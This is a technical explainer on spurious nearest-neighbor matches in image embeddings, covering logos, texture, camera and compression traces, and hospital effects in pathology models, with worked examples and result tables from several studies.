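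The contributions are approximate. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey that covers BiLRP on text, explains that the method essentially replaces the network's computations with linear ones around a reference input. A contribution of 5 is therefore an estimate of the logo's share of the score, and erasing the logo may not lower the score by exactly 5.

### A logo on two garbage trucks

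*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) applies BiLRP to networks trained without class labels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements, and researchers use his name for models that are right for the wrong reasons. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of the team works, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the preprint.

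In one example, the team compared two ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks that had the same kind of text logo in the lower left corner. CLIP's similarity score was based on the logos, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores were based on the trucks. The difference probably comes from how the networks were trained. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and lettering often helps to identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give two altered crops of the same photograph similar embeddings, and a crop often cuts off the corners.

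The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's embeddings to tell eight kinds of truck apart, and inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs. They also trained classifiers for 16 kinds of fish, because they had found with BiLRP that all three networks matched the people holding the fish rather than the fish. For the fish test, they kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

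| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, text features removed | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

In the truck test, CLIP's classifier made 78 errors with the logo added, and 43 of them were wrong predictions of "garbage truck". For the other networks, that class accounted for less than 15% of the errors. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%, which is good evidence that lettering caused the drop. Removing 20 such maps lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so removing the extra maps evidently discarded useful information too.

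The fish result is weaker. SimCLR's accuracy was 78.6% on photographs with people and 78.4% on those without, both below its 82.2% on the full set. Accuracy can be lower on both subsets only if they weight the classes differently from the full set, so this difference in weighting probably explains much of SimCLR's drop. Barlow Twins was clearly less accurate on photographs with people (75.6%) than on those without (81.1%).

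All these accuracies come from trained classifiers, and Kauffmann and colleagues selected the pairs for BiLRP themselves rather than retrieving them as nearest neighbors. Their closest evidence about neighbors comes from maps of the embeddings, which include every truck photograph both with and without the added logo. They made the maps with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together. For CLIP, the photographs with logos formed separate clusters from those without, which suggests that a photograph with a logo would mostly retrieve others with logos. The maps for the other networks showed no such separation. But t-SNE distorts distances, so a count of the actual neighbors would be much better evidence.

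### Annotations on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 535 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub with 2,597 older, COVID-negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. For the pairs of COVID-positive X-rays they examined, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations on both images rather than to the lungs.

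A classifier trained on these embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases. It got every NIH image right but scored only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the negatives. That 40% is a rough estimate, since it represents ten of only 25 GitHub negatives in the test set. But those ten X-rays were the classifier's only false positives, so its overall false positive rate of 14% greatly understates the problem on GitHub images.

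This classifier was a linear support vector machine, and its output can also take the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y(x,x_i) + \theta,$$

where $y(x,x_i)$ is the similarity between the new X-ray and training X-ray *i*, $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight, and θ is a constant. This resembles a nearest-neighbor vote, since each training example pushes the answer toward its own label in proportion to its similarity. An annotation that inflates the similarity therefore affects both kinds of classifier. The support vector machine can at least learn weights that partly cancel a misleading cue, which a plain vote among neighbors can't do.

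The researchers suggest that the false alarms arose because the annotations on the GitHub negatives differed from those on the NIH negatives, which were usually annotated in the upper right corner. This is plausible, but they didn't erase the annotations and test again. The two collections also come from different hospitals and equipment, so the annotations may not fully explain the false alarms.

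Printed characters are sometimes the feature that should determine a match. Eberle and colleagues compared scanned astronomical tables from old textbooks to find tables with the same numbers. VGG-16 failed to tell the digits apart and based part of its similarity score on the table borders, which were a spurious cue. A network they designed to detect pairs of digits matched the numbers correctly, even when the numbers were in different places on the page.

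### Does the shared mark decide the match?

Two pictures can share a logo even when the logo isn't why one was retrieved for the other. In the example with two-number embeddings, the logos contributed 5 of the 8 points. Suppose the only other candidate is a picture of a truck with no logo, and its embedding is (0, 3). It scores 6, so the picture with the logo ranks first. If erasing the query's logo changes the query to (0.5, 2), the picture with the logo drops to 3 and the truck stays at 6. The truck would then rank first, which means the logo decided the original match.

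Suppose instead that the other candidate is a poorer match for the truck, with the embedding (0, 1). It scores 2 with or without the logo erased, so the picture with the logo wins 8 to 2 before the erasure and 3 to 2 after it. BiLRP would explain the winning pair the same way as in the earlier case, even though the winner is a spurious neighbor only in that earlier case. The explanation shows that the logo contributed to the score, but we have to rank the candidates again without the logo to learn whether it decided the winner.

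In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a picture without painting over them, which could help here because gray paint can cause errors. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and processes them as a sequence, so the researchers could drop a patch from the sequence. They dropped each of a picture's 196 patches in turn and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then compared the average and largest influence of patches outside the object's bounding box with those of patches inside it.

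For watermarks, comparing the largest values is more useful than comparing the averages. Suppose removing any one of the 96 patches inside the box lowers confidence by 0.05. Of the 100 patches outside, two contain lettering and each lower confidence by 0.2 when removed, while the other 98 have no effect. The ratio of the averages is 0.004/0.05, or 0.08, which looks harmless, but the ratio of the largest values is 0.2/0.05, or 4. The method still misses a watermark printed across the object, because those patches count as part of the object. It may also underestimate the effect of a long line of text that stays legible when one patch is removed.

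Kang and colleagues name watermarks as a common source of spurious signals in the ImageNet classes where several networks relied on such signals. Neuhaus and colleagues screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. The retrieval equivalent of their test with object-free photographs would be to search with a picture of a bare logo and see whether the results include garbage trucks. If they did, that would show that the logo can produce a match, but not that it outweighs the truck when both are in the picture.

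Both studies measured class predictions, so they can't show how often a watermark determines the nearest neighbors. In a vision transformer, one could test this directly by dropping the patches that contain the watermark from the query, recomputing its embedding and repeating the search.

### Texture and shape

Texture is harder to remove because it is part of the object. A network has a texture bias if it tends to classify objects by surface patterns, such as fur or wood grain, when these conflict with shape. Robert Geirhos and others tested for this in 2019 with cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. When shown a knife with elephant skin, people tended to answer "knife", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant".

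Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same 1,200 pictures. A standard ResNet-50 network chose the texture's class for 48.4% of them, the shape's class for 11.7%, and neither for the rest. The usual measure, shape bias, counts only the pictures where the network chose one of those two classes, so it is 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

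They also found each picture's five nearest neighbors by Euclidean distance and used their votes to classify the match as texture, shape, both or neither. They excluded pictures made from the same shape or texture photograph as the query, so the match couldn't come from a shared source photograph. The table gives the results in percent for four ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks. The "neighbors" column applies the shape-bias formula to the votes.

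| Training task | Texture votes | Shape votes | Shape bias, neighbors | Shape bias, class predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict object labels | 60.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| Predict how far a picture was rotated | 42.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 32.3 |
| Match altered copies of a picture | 40.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.4 |
| Generate and encode pictures (BigBiGAN) | 34.9 | 15.9 | 31.3 | 31.9 |

These texture votes are far above chance. Most of the collection matches a given query in neither texture nor shape, so texture usually needs three of the five neighbors to win, and five random pictures would include at least three texture matches well under 1% of the time. The exclusion rule probably also put texture at a disadvantage. The collection has three photographs for each texture class and ten for each shape class, so the rule removed about a third of the possible texture matches but only a tenth of the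 shape matches.

The older AlexNet network gave less one-sided results. About three quarters of the votes went to "neither" in two of its three versions, and the version trained on rotation slightly favored shape, by 13.4% to 10.2%.

The table also shows that class predictions are a poor guide to neighbors. The rotation network and BigBiGAN have almost the same shape bias in their class predictions, but their neighbors differ greatly. A classifier can learn to give more weight to the embedding dimensions that encode shape, while Euclidean distance weights all dimensions equally. Hermann and colleagues trained a classifier to recover the shape's class from the late layers of a ResNet-50, and it reached 66.2% accuracy, against 6.25% by chance. Those layers therefore still contained much of the information about shape, even though the network's class predictions mostly followed texture.

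*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that SimCLR made 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions by texture, about the same as Inception-V3, a network trained with labels. This suggests that texture is prominent in SimCLR's embedding, but it doesn't show what share of SimCLR's neighbors match on texture.

The neighbor test shows which feature determines the match when texture and shape conflict, but not how often they conflict. In ordinary photographs, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant's shape, so a neighbor matched on skin will usually have the right label. The test pictures are also imperfect, since people asked to name the texture were right only 14.2% of the time. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the basic finding. All the networks in the neighbor test date from 2020 or earlier, so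 its percentages shouldn't be applied to recent ones such as DINOv3.

A match on texture isn't always spurious, since a leopard's coat identifies the animal. Fine texture can also affect distances computed directly from pixels, without a neural network. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a detector that finds manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph's pixels are from those of its nearest defect-free examples. Part of that distance came from harmless detail such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles. When a smoother resizing method removed the finest detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures before training and testing nearly eliminated the loss in overall performance.

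Training can also change how much a model relies on texture rather than shape. Hermann and colleagues found that small random crops, a standard part of training, increased texture bias, probably because a small crop shows an object's surface but not its outline. With larger crops, color changes, blur, noise and longer training, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They measured this only in class predictions, so the retrieved neighbors may have changed by a different amount.

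## Neighbors matched on camera and file-compression traces

Cameras and photo software leave marks that, unlike a logo or a strip of beach, hardly anyone can see, such as the slight loss of fine detail when a phone saves a picture as a JPEG file. These metadata traces are in the pixels, so a network can pick them up without reading the file's record of its camera and settings. Like texture, they remain in an object after software cuts it out of its background.

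In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how much such traces affect the embeddings of 47 pretrained networks, without training them further. Of these, 24 are contrastive vision-language networks (CLIP and its relatives), 11 are supervised networks trained to predict ImageNet's labels, and 12 are self-supervised networks, such as DINOv2, trained on images alone.

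### Traces of the file and traces of the camera

Processing traces arise after the picture is taken. The team studied JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and interpolation, the rule for calculating new pixel values during resizing. Software can apply all of these to any picture, so the team made their own examples from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. For JPEG, they combined three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two ways of storing color, giving six settings.

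Some of the other settings are less subtle. The sharpening formula is

$$\text{sharp}(I) = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)\,\text{blur}(I),$$

and the strongest version, with α = 4, is four times the picture minus three times a blurred copy of it. A careful viewer would probably notice that, so the JPEG results are better evidence that invisible traces matter.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. With embeddings from the best vision-language networks, the classifier was more than 80% accurate on ImageNet for JPEG compression, where guessing would be 16.7% accurate, and for sharpening and resizing, where guessing would be 33.3% accurate. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, and the self-supervised networks generally gave the lowest accuracy on all four.

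Acquisition traces come from the camera and its settings, including the maker, model, exposure time and aperture (the size of the lens opening). Nobody can add these traces to an existing picture, so the team needed photographs whose files recorded the camera and settings. They built FlickrExif, a collection of 356,459 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They sampled photographs from every month between January 2000 and August 2024, taking at most ten per photographer per month.

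In these photographs, unlike the processed ones, the subject can hint at the camera settings. Photographers tend to use long lenses for birds and high light sensitivity at night, so a classifier could predict the focal length by recognizing a bird. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95% of each picture, leaving only a thin rim. They chose that figure because the networks could no longer recognize ImageNet classes from what remained. Even so, with features from any of the vision-language networks, the classifier picked the right camera maker out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Its accuracy exceeded 30% with some of these networks but with none of the self-supervised ones. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that a picture's content also helps identify its camera.

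The masking method affected the results. In the version presented at ICCV, Ramos and colleagues found that self-supervised networks retained much less camera information than most vision-language networks. But a network normally crops a picture before processing it, and cropping a picture that is already masked trims the visible rim. In the revised version, the researchers cropped all pictures in the same way before masking them. The differences between the families narrowed, and self-supervised networks even gave the best results for some attributes. Some of the original difference probably arose because certain networks received less of the rim.

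### How many neighbors share the query's camera type

The team also counted how often a photograph's nearest neighbors came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not. The smartphones were from Apple, Google, Huawei, Xiaomi and Motorola, and the other cameras were from Canon, Nikon, Fujifilm, Panasonic and Olympus.

The chance level for this count depends on the mix of cameras. If a share *p* of the photographs comes from smartphones and the network ignores cameras entirely, an average query shares its camera type with

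$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

of its neighbors. With equal groups, this is 50%. With one smartphone picture in five, it is 68%, and a count of 70% would mean almost nothing.

FlickrExif as a whole isn't balanced. According to its accompanying notes, Ramos and colleagues kept any imbalance from Flickr's search results. But they drew a separate subset with equal numbers in each group for each classifier test, and they give 50% as the chance level for camera type. They don't say whether the neighbor count used this balanced subset, but the results suggest that it used a set close to balanced. Their lowest reported figure is 52.4%, for the 50 nearest neighbors of a supervised network called ViT-H/14. A network that ignored cameras would score about the chance level, and one that responded to them would normally score higher, so chance can hardly be above 52.4%. By the formula, the smaller group must then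 make up at least 39% of the pictures.

The table gives the percentage of neighbors that have the same camera type as the query. It shows two networks from each family, apparently the ones with the highest and lowest rates.

| Network | Family | 10 neighbors | 25 neighbors | 50 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | Vision-language | 70.0 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Vision-language | 59.0 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
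| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Supervised | 53.1 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | Self-supervised | 58.3 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Self-supervised | 54.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 |

Seven of CLIP's ten nearest neighbors share the query's camera type, compared with about five expected by chance. For DINOv2, the number exceeds chance by less than half a neighbor.

This count doesn't establish that two of CLIP's ten neighbors are spurious, because the researchers didn't mask the pictures for it, and people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras. The photographs also span almost 25 years, and smartphones appear only in the later part, so CLIP could match two phone pictures because both show recent cars or clothes. Content alone probably doesn't account for CLIP's figure, since every network in the table was tested on the same pictures and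 most had much smaller excesses. But the count can't rule out that CLIP groups content differently from the other networks.

### Changing the compression of one class

A second experiment comes much closer to the definition of a spurious neighbor, because it changes the trace and leaves the scene alone. Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier to predict the labels of ImageNet and iNaturalist pictures, with *k* = 10 and *k* = 1 respectively. They compared several ways of processing the reference set:

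- **All-same:** every stored picture has the same setting as the query. This is the baseline.
- **All-diff:** every stored picture has one setting, which differs from the query's.
- **Pos-same:** only the stored pictures of the query's own class share its setting, and those of all other classes have a different one.
- **Neg-same:** only the stored pictures of other classes share the query's setting, and those of its own class have a different one.
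- **Uniform:** each stored picture gets a random setting.

As a simple model, suppose the similarity of two pictures is their match in content, plus 0.06 if they have the same compression. The best candidate from the right class has a content match of 0.70, and the best from a wrong class has 0.66.

| Arrangement | Right-class candidate | Wrong-class candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All-same | 0.76 | 0.72 |
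| All-diff | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Pos-same | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Neg-same | 0.70 | 0.72 |

If both candidates get the bonus, or neither does, it cancels out. Under pos-same, it widens the right candidate's lead. Under neg-same, it puts the wrong candidate first because it exceeds the 0.04 difference in content.

The real results follow this pattern. For the sensitive networks, accuracy depended heavily on whether the right class or the wrong ones shared the query's setting. JPEG compression had the largest effect overall, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation mostly had no significant effect.

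Ramos and colleagues chart each network's accuracy without printing the values, but they give counts for one query. They retrieved its ten nearest neighbors under different JPEG settings, using a ConvNeXt-L vision-language network that was among the most affected. Four of the ten neighbors had the right class in the baseline, eight under pos-same and two under neg-same.

The rise from four to eight correct neighbors shows the effect of compression as clearly as the drop to two does. The pictures' content was the same in both cases, so at least four of the eight were retrieved because they shared the query's compression and competing pictures no longer did. Those neighbors are spurious even though their labels are correct.

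Self-supervised networks were the least affected. In a blog post about the study, Ramos and colleagues suggest zooming in on the chart to see how small the effect is. In a later paper, *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's labels and found it only mildly affected. The gap between its accuracy under pos-same and under neg-same was 2.7 percentage points for JPEG compression and 4.2 for resizing, while its ordinary nearest-neighbor accuracy was 78.2%.

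Pos-same and neg-same are artificial because the researchers had to build a different reference set for every test picture, using its true label to decide how to process the rest. No real collection is arranged around each query like this, although a similar arrangement could occur by chance for an individual query. The uniform arrangement is more realistic, and both it and all-diff usually lowered accuracy only slightly compared with the baseline.

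The simple model also explains why random settings do so little harm. ImageNet has about 1,280 stored pictures per class, and with six JPEG settings, more than 200 of them share the query's setting. Wrong classes have the same proportion of matching pictures, so the matches don't favor the correct class or the wrong ones by much. Random settings can do more harm when a class is very small. If it has only five stored pictures, the chance that none of them shares the query's setting is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%, and the result is a mild version of neg-same.

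The baseline also contains traces, because ImageNet's pictures had already been through cameras and compression software before the team applied its own processing. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an added trace, and the older traces may still influence which neighbors rank first. For the same reason, recompressing a whole collection to one setting may not fully solve the problem.

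### One scene, two cameras

Real cameras are harder to test, because two photographers rarely take the same picture. The team therefore took its own photographs to build PairCams, a collection of 730 pairs. Each pair shows one object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The team kept the flash off and left exposure and white balance on automatic.

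The task is to find the other photograph of the same scene. If the query is a phone picture of a teapot, the reference set contains the older camera's picture of that teapot, along with distractor pictures of other scenes. In one version of the test, the distractors also come from older cameras, so the camera gives no candidate an advantage. In the other version, which is the neg-same arrangement with real cameras, the distractors come from phones, so only the wrong candidates share the query's camera type.

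Ramos and colleagues measured recall at 1, the share of queries for which the right photograph comes first. It was lower for all 47 networks when the distractors shared the query's camera type. Vision-language networks had the largest differences, and a network with nearly perfect recall could drop below 0.85, which means that more than 15 of every 100 queries retrieved a different scene even though an almost identical picture of the right one was available.

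This is stronger evidence than the neighbor count on FlickrExif. Each scene has both a phone version and an older-camera version, so the type of distractor can change without changing what the distractors show. A preference for recent cars or clothes therefore can't explain the drop.

PairCams is less informative about which trace causes the effect. Its devices range from a 2004 Olympus to phones from 2023, and their pictures may differ visibly in color, contrast and noise. The test also can't separate the type of camera from its age. In the published list of devices, the two groups are equal in size only if ten pictures from a 2013 Motorola phone count as older-camera pictures. The networks could be responding to the look of newer cameras in general rather than to anything particular to phones.

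The task is also unusually strict because each query has exactly one right answer, which always comes from the other type of camera. In an ordinary collection with dozens of teapot pictures from both types, a teapot query would probably still return a teapot, and the camera might only affect which one.

### Why some networks are more sensitive

Vision-language networks were the most sensitive family in nearly every test, and self-supervised networks were usually the least sensitive, but the families overlap. In the neighbor count, the lowest rate for a vision-language network (SigLIP) is less than one point above the highest rate for a self-supervised network (MoCo v3). A supervised network, ViT-H/14, has the lowest rate of all. Other supervised networks, mainly ConvNeXts, were fairly sensitive to processing, and the vision-language network that revealed the most about processing was also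 a ConvNeXt.

Input resolution may be part of the reason, along with the ConvNeXt design. All four supervised ConvNeXts in the study use images 384 pixels wide, while the other supervised networks use images 224 pixels wide. Larger images keep more of the fine detail that contains these traces, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the resolution.

A network can also retain a trace without ranking neighbors by it. In the revised masking test, some self-supervised networks retained as much information about the camera as vision-language networks did, but camera type and compression had less effect on the self-supervised networks' neighbors. A trained classifier can detect a weak signal that has little influence on distances, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments on shape and texture.

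Ramos and colleagues suspected that the main difference is augmentation, the random altering of pictures during training. DINOv2, for instance, learned from pictures with random color changes, conversion to gray and blur. A network that has to produce similar embeddings for a sharp picture and a blurred copy can't rely much on the finest detail. CLIP-type networks usually train with much lighter changes.

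To test this, the team trained a small CLIP-type network on about 15 million captioned pictures, once in the usual way and once with DINOv2's color changes and blur. They repeated the comparison with a network that had already trained on a much larger collection. In both cases, the color changes and blur made the processing settings much harder for a classifier to recover and greatly reduced their effect on the nearest-neighbor labels. Camera information also became harder to recover, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

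The comparison kept the design, the pictures and the training goal the same, so it is good evidence that augmentation matters. But augmentation can't be the only cause. The researchers point out that SigLIP trains without heavy augmentation, yet retains less information about JPEG compression than other vision-language networks. They also acknowledge that they could not identify the source in existing networks, because the training data is private and retraining is expensive. Stojnić and colleagues have since traced much of the sensitivity to links between metadata and labels in the training data.

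Reducing the sensitivity isn't desirable for every task. CLIP-type networks can detect AI-generated pictures by nearest-neighbor search, and Ramos and colleagues presume that this ability has the same origin as the sensitivity to cameras and compression. For a classifier that separates generated pictures from photographs, neighbors that share faint traces of how a picture was made are the right ones to retrieve, because those traces are part of what the labels describe.

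## Neighbors matched on hospital, stain and scanner

An ordinary photograph carries traces of one camera and its software, but a pathology image also carries traces of how the slide was prepared. A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, embeds it in paraffin wax, cuts it into very thin slices and stains them, usually with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes the digital image. Laboratories differ at every step, and each tends to repeat its own routine, so images of two unrelated tumors from one hospital can share a tint and a pattern of scanner noise.

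*Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) shows examples of spurious cues in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumor slides. Slides from one contributor, Indivumed, have a similar purplish color regardless of organ. Noise also appears in the empty background when software boosts a slide's contrast, and it probably runs through the tissue too. The color and noise are spurious because the archive's labels are for cancer type.

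### An image search for prostate cancers

Dehkharghanian and colleagues embedded 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions with two networks of the same design. DenseNet121 was trained only on photographs of non-medical objects, while KimiaNet was trained on TCGA slides to distinguish 30 cancer subtypes. Neither was trained to recognize hospitals, but a small classifier trained on the embeddings picked the right institution out of the 24 largest contributors 70% of the time with DenseNet121 and 86% with KimiaNet. Accuracy was higher with KimiaNet within every type of cancer, so the difference can't be due only to certain hospitals specializing in certain cancers.

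The team then tested image search. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, so they sampled about 55 patches from each. To compare two slides, they matched each patch in the first to its closest patch in the second, then took the median distance between matched patches. Each search covered only slides with the query's diagnosis, so cancer type couldn't influence which hospital the results came from.

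Ten of the 40 prostate cancer slides came from the University of Pittsburgh. Of the 50 nearest results for those ten slides, five for each, 43 were also from Pittsburgh. Dehkharghanian and colleagues put the number expected by chance at "around 10", which is slightly low. It should be 12.5 if a query can retrieve itself, or about 11.5 if it can't, since nine of the other 39 slides are from Pittsburgh. They don't say which applies. But even if all ten queries retrieved themselves, 33 of the other 40 results would be from Pittsburgh, compared with about nine expected by chance.

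All 50 results have the right label, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, as with the cow on the beach. But the count doesn't prove that stain or scanner caused the matches. TCGA's hospitals also differ in their patients' tumor stage, gene expression and survival, and some patients contributed more than one slide, so some of the Pittsburgh tissue may really look alike. That similarity seems unlikely to account for an excess of more than 30 results out of 50.

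### The robustness index

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on big collections of slides and then used as a starting point for many tasks. They used TCGA slides of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancer from five medical centers. TCGA had slides for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and center. For each of the 20, they took ten patches from each of ten slides, for a total of 2,000 patches.

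They then retrieved each patch's 50 nearest neighbors by cosine distance and computed the robustness index,

$$R_{50} = \frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n},$$

where *n* is the number of patches, $b_i$ is how many of the 50 neighbors of patch *i* have its cancer type, and $m_i$ is how many come from its center. Suppose one query's 50 neighbors divide up as follows.

| | Same center | Other center |
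|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 20 | 5 |
| Other cancer type | 20 | 5 |

Of these, 25 share the cancer type and 40 share the center, so this query alone would give 25/40, or 0.625. The real index adds up the counts for all 2,000 queries before dividing.

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. For every model except Virchow2, the center influenced which patches were among the nearest 200 more than the cancer type did.

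The meaning of a score of 1 depends on the dataset. In this one, breast and colon cancer slides came from five centers, stomach from four, and liver and lung from three. Two of the centers supplied all five cancer types, one supplied four, and two supplied three. Two patches picked at random share a cancer type 21% of the time and a center 21% of the time, so a random ranking would score 1. Nine of the ten models scored below 1. A model with such a score can still match on cancer type far more often than chance if it matches on center even more often.

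The neutral score depends on the number of classes and centers. If a dataset had two classes and ten centers in equal proportions, a random ranking would match half the neighbors on class and a tenth on center, for a score of 5, so a score of 1.2 would be far worse than random. Scores also depend on *k*. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 instead of 50, so its scores aren't directly comparable with de Jong and colleagues' even though the formula is the same.

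### Same-center confounders

A low index shows that neighbors often share the query's center, but not that this leads to wrong labels. To find out whether it does, de Jong and colleagues examined the queries that a nearest-neighbor vote got wrong. Each error comes from the neighbors with the winning wrong label, and those that are also from the query's center are same-center confounders. For example, if a breast cancer patch from Memorial Sloan Kettering gets the label "colon cancer", the colon cancer patches from Memorial Sloan Kettering among its neighbors are same-center confounders.

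The researchers restricted this count to breast and colon cancer because both had slides from all five centers. If center had no effect on which neighbors were retrieved, about 20% of the responsible neighbors would come from the query's own center. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was over 95% among the closest wrong-class neighbors.

This is better evidence than the index because the baseline covers only neighbors of the wrong class, and any general resemblance between breast and colon tissue should bring in colon patches from the other four centers too. But the percentage covers only errors, so it doesn't show how often Phikon-v2 confused the two cancers. On the full set of five cancers, a classifier trained on its embeddings named the right type 83% of the time, which was better than most, and the right center 99% of the time.

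That classifier used logistic regression, which, like the support vector machine for chest X-rays, can learn to discount a misleading cue. This apparently didn't solve the problem, since logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that nearest-neighbor votes more often got wrong because of their center.

### Patches from the query's own slide

This dataset has ten patches per slide, so up to nine of a query's 50 neighbors could be from its own slide. De Jong and colleagues don't mention excluding them. These patches always share the query's cancer type and center, so each adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of the index and pulls it toward 1. For example, if 12 of the other neighbors shared the query's cancer type and 24 shared its center, the index would be 12/24, or 0.5, without own-slide patches and 21/33, or 0.64, with nine of them.

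For the nine models below 1, any such patches would therefore have made the center's influence look smaller than it was. They can't have affected the count of same-center confounders, because every patch from a slide has that slide's cancer type. But they may well have inflated the classification accuracies, since de Jong and colleagues also don't mention keeping all of a slide's patches on the same side of the train-test split.

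A patch's nearest neighbors can come mostly from its own slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven networks on 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, one per patient. Depending on the network, 55% to 64% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbors came from its own slide. That is more than three times the share expected from a network that matched only the tissue pattern, which would be about 16% based on the published counts of benign patches and patches with each Gleason pattern (a grade of how abnormal the glands look). The paper's own chance level of 11%, or one slide in nine, is a little too low because each slide has a different mix of these patterns.

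All nine slides came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain this result. It reflects some mixture of how the laboratory prepared each slide and what the patient's tissue looks like, but only the preparation is clearly a spurious cue. Whatever the mixture, reference patches from the query's own slide make a classifier look more accurate than it is. When five neighbors voted on the tissue pattern, they were right 72% to 80% of the time if the reference patches came from the query's slide, but only 47% to 60% if they came from the other eight slides.

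### How PathoROB redefined the index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built a benchmark called PathoROB from four datasets that cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. PathoROB has a robustness index too, but defines it differently. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe the calculation. It leaves out all patches from the query's own slide and then counts only two kinds of neighbor:

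$$\text{RI} = \frac{\text{SO}}{\text{SO}+\text{OS}},$$

where SO is the number of neighbors with the same class but another center, and OS is the number with another class but the same center, both totaled over all queries. A neighbor that shares both class and center doesn't count, because either could have brought it close. A neighbor that shares neither doesn't count either.

In the table of 50 neighbors above, SO is 5 and OS is 20. If none of the 50 came from the query's slide, the new index is 5/25, or 0.2, while the old formula gave 0.625 for the same neighbors. The old index has no upper limit and the new one runs from 0 to 1, so scores under the two definitions aren't comparable.

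The new index still depends on the number of classes and centers. With *C* classes and *M* centers in equal proportions, a random ranking scores

$$\frac{M-1}{M+C-2}.$$

PathoROB's Camelyon dataset has tumor and normal lymph-node tissue from two centers, so the neutral score is 0.5. Its esophagus dataset has six kinds of tissue from three centers, so the neutral score is 2/7, about 0.29. Many papers report the index as an average across datasets, which mixes these different neutral scores.

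Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 models they tested. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Grisi and colleagues also tested 20 pathology models, along with DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows some of their results on Camelyon, using a vote of 11 neighbors. The accuracies give each class equal weight, and "patches counted" is the share of queries with at least one SO or OS neighbor among the 11.

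| Network | Tumor or normal, accuracy | Center, accuracy | Robustness index | Patches counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68.0% |

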